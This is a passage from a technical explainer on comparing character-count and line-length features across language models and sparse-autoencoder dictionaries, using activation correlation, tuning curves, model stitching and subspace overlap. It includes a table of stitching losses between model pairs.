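Features can be compared by running the same text through both models and correlating their activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons in their 2024 study of random seeds. For line-length features, the text would have to be wrapped, and comparing models with different tokenizers would also require a common set of positions, such as the ends of words. Differences in width lower the correlation, so the narrow feature in the circle example would match poorly with the broad one covering it. Nobody appears to have published such a correlation for line-length features across two different models.

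Tuning curves are easier to compare because the models don't need a common tokenizer. This is the only one of the three methods that researchers are known to have used on line-length features. Gurnee and colleagues used it across dictionary sizes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used it to pair transcoder features with neurons. Comparisons between models have so far been informal. T-Tech's curves for Llama and Gemma look broadly like Haiku's, but there is no published score for how closely they agree. A stricter comparison would plot each feature's average activation against both the character count and the line width, which would separate features like the three that Haiku uses for 20 to 45 characters.

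Model stitching learns a direct translation between two models' activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a map of the form

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

from the residual stream of model A to that of model B, together with a second map in the opposite direction. Both models came from the same family. The researchers then ran the first part of one model, translated its activations and finished the calculation in the other. The table gives the resulting next-token loss (lower is better).

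| First part | Second part | Loss after stitching | Second model's normal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | 3.99 | 3.14 |
| Pythia-160m | Pythia-70m | 4.21 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.28 | 2.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.73 | 2.52 |

The translations keep a lot of information, but not all of it. Pythia and Gemma models stitched from the smaller model to the larger one do worse than the smaller model alone. But on eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70m and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160m were about as accurate on average as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

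The same approach would suit line length. A researcher could translate one model's average vector for each character count and check whether the results fall near the second model's vectors for the same counts. Success would be stronger evidence than similar-looking curves in the two models, because the map would have to translate the count correctly along with everything else. Choosing the training text is difficult, though, because a map trained on wrapped text might learn to construct the count from other signals, as a linear probe can, while one trained on ordinary text might ignore a count that rarely matters there. Chen and colleagues studied other kinds of features, and there seems to be no published stitching experiment on line length.

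### Comparing subspaces instead of single features

In the circle example, only the plane spanned by each dictionary's features fully reflects that both dictionaries describe the same model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this situation with artificial data, creating 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confining 20 of them to a single plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another seed only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered similar subspaces for that group. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each training run produced a different set.

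The T-Tech researchers also trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The directions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted well for those in the others, even though few individual latents matched. Chance could explain some of this, because the unstable latents' effective dimension was about 60% of the residual stream's, or more than 450 of 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces that large would overlap considerably. A character-count subspace has perhaps three to six dimensions, so finding the same one twice would be much stronger evidence.

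To compare two dictionaries, a researcher would first need to decide which features in each one represent the count. Bhalla and colleagues found that Goodfire's approach of grouping latents by when they are active works better than grouping them by decoder direction. On wrapped text, the researcher could group features by their tuning curves. The researcher could then measure how much of the variance among the count averages each group's span captures, and how much the two spans overlap.

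Two models with residual streams of different sizes don't have a common space in which to compare spans. Stitching is one solution, but a simpler one is to subtract the overall mean from each model's 150 count averages, calculate the cosine similarity between every pair within each model, and compare the two tables of similarities. This doesn't use a dictionary, so differences in how SAEs divide the curve can't affect it.

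However, these comparisons may overstate agreement. Like the PCA plots, they need a control for models that track only the number of tokens. Comparing subspaces also misses information in the individual features, such as whether a model has a separate response for positions close to the end of the line.
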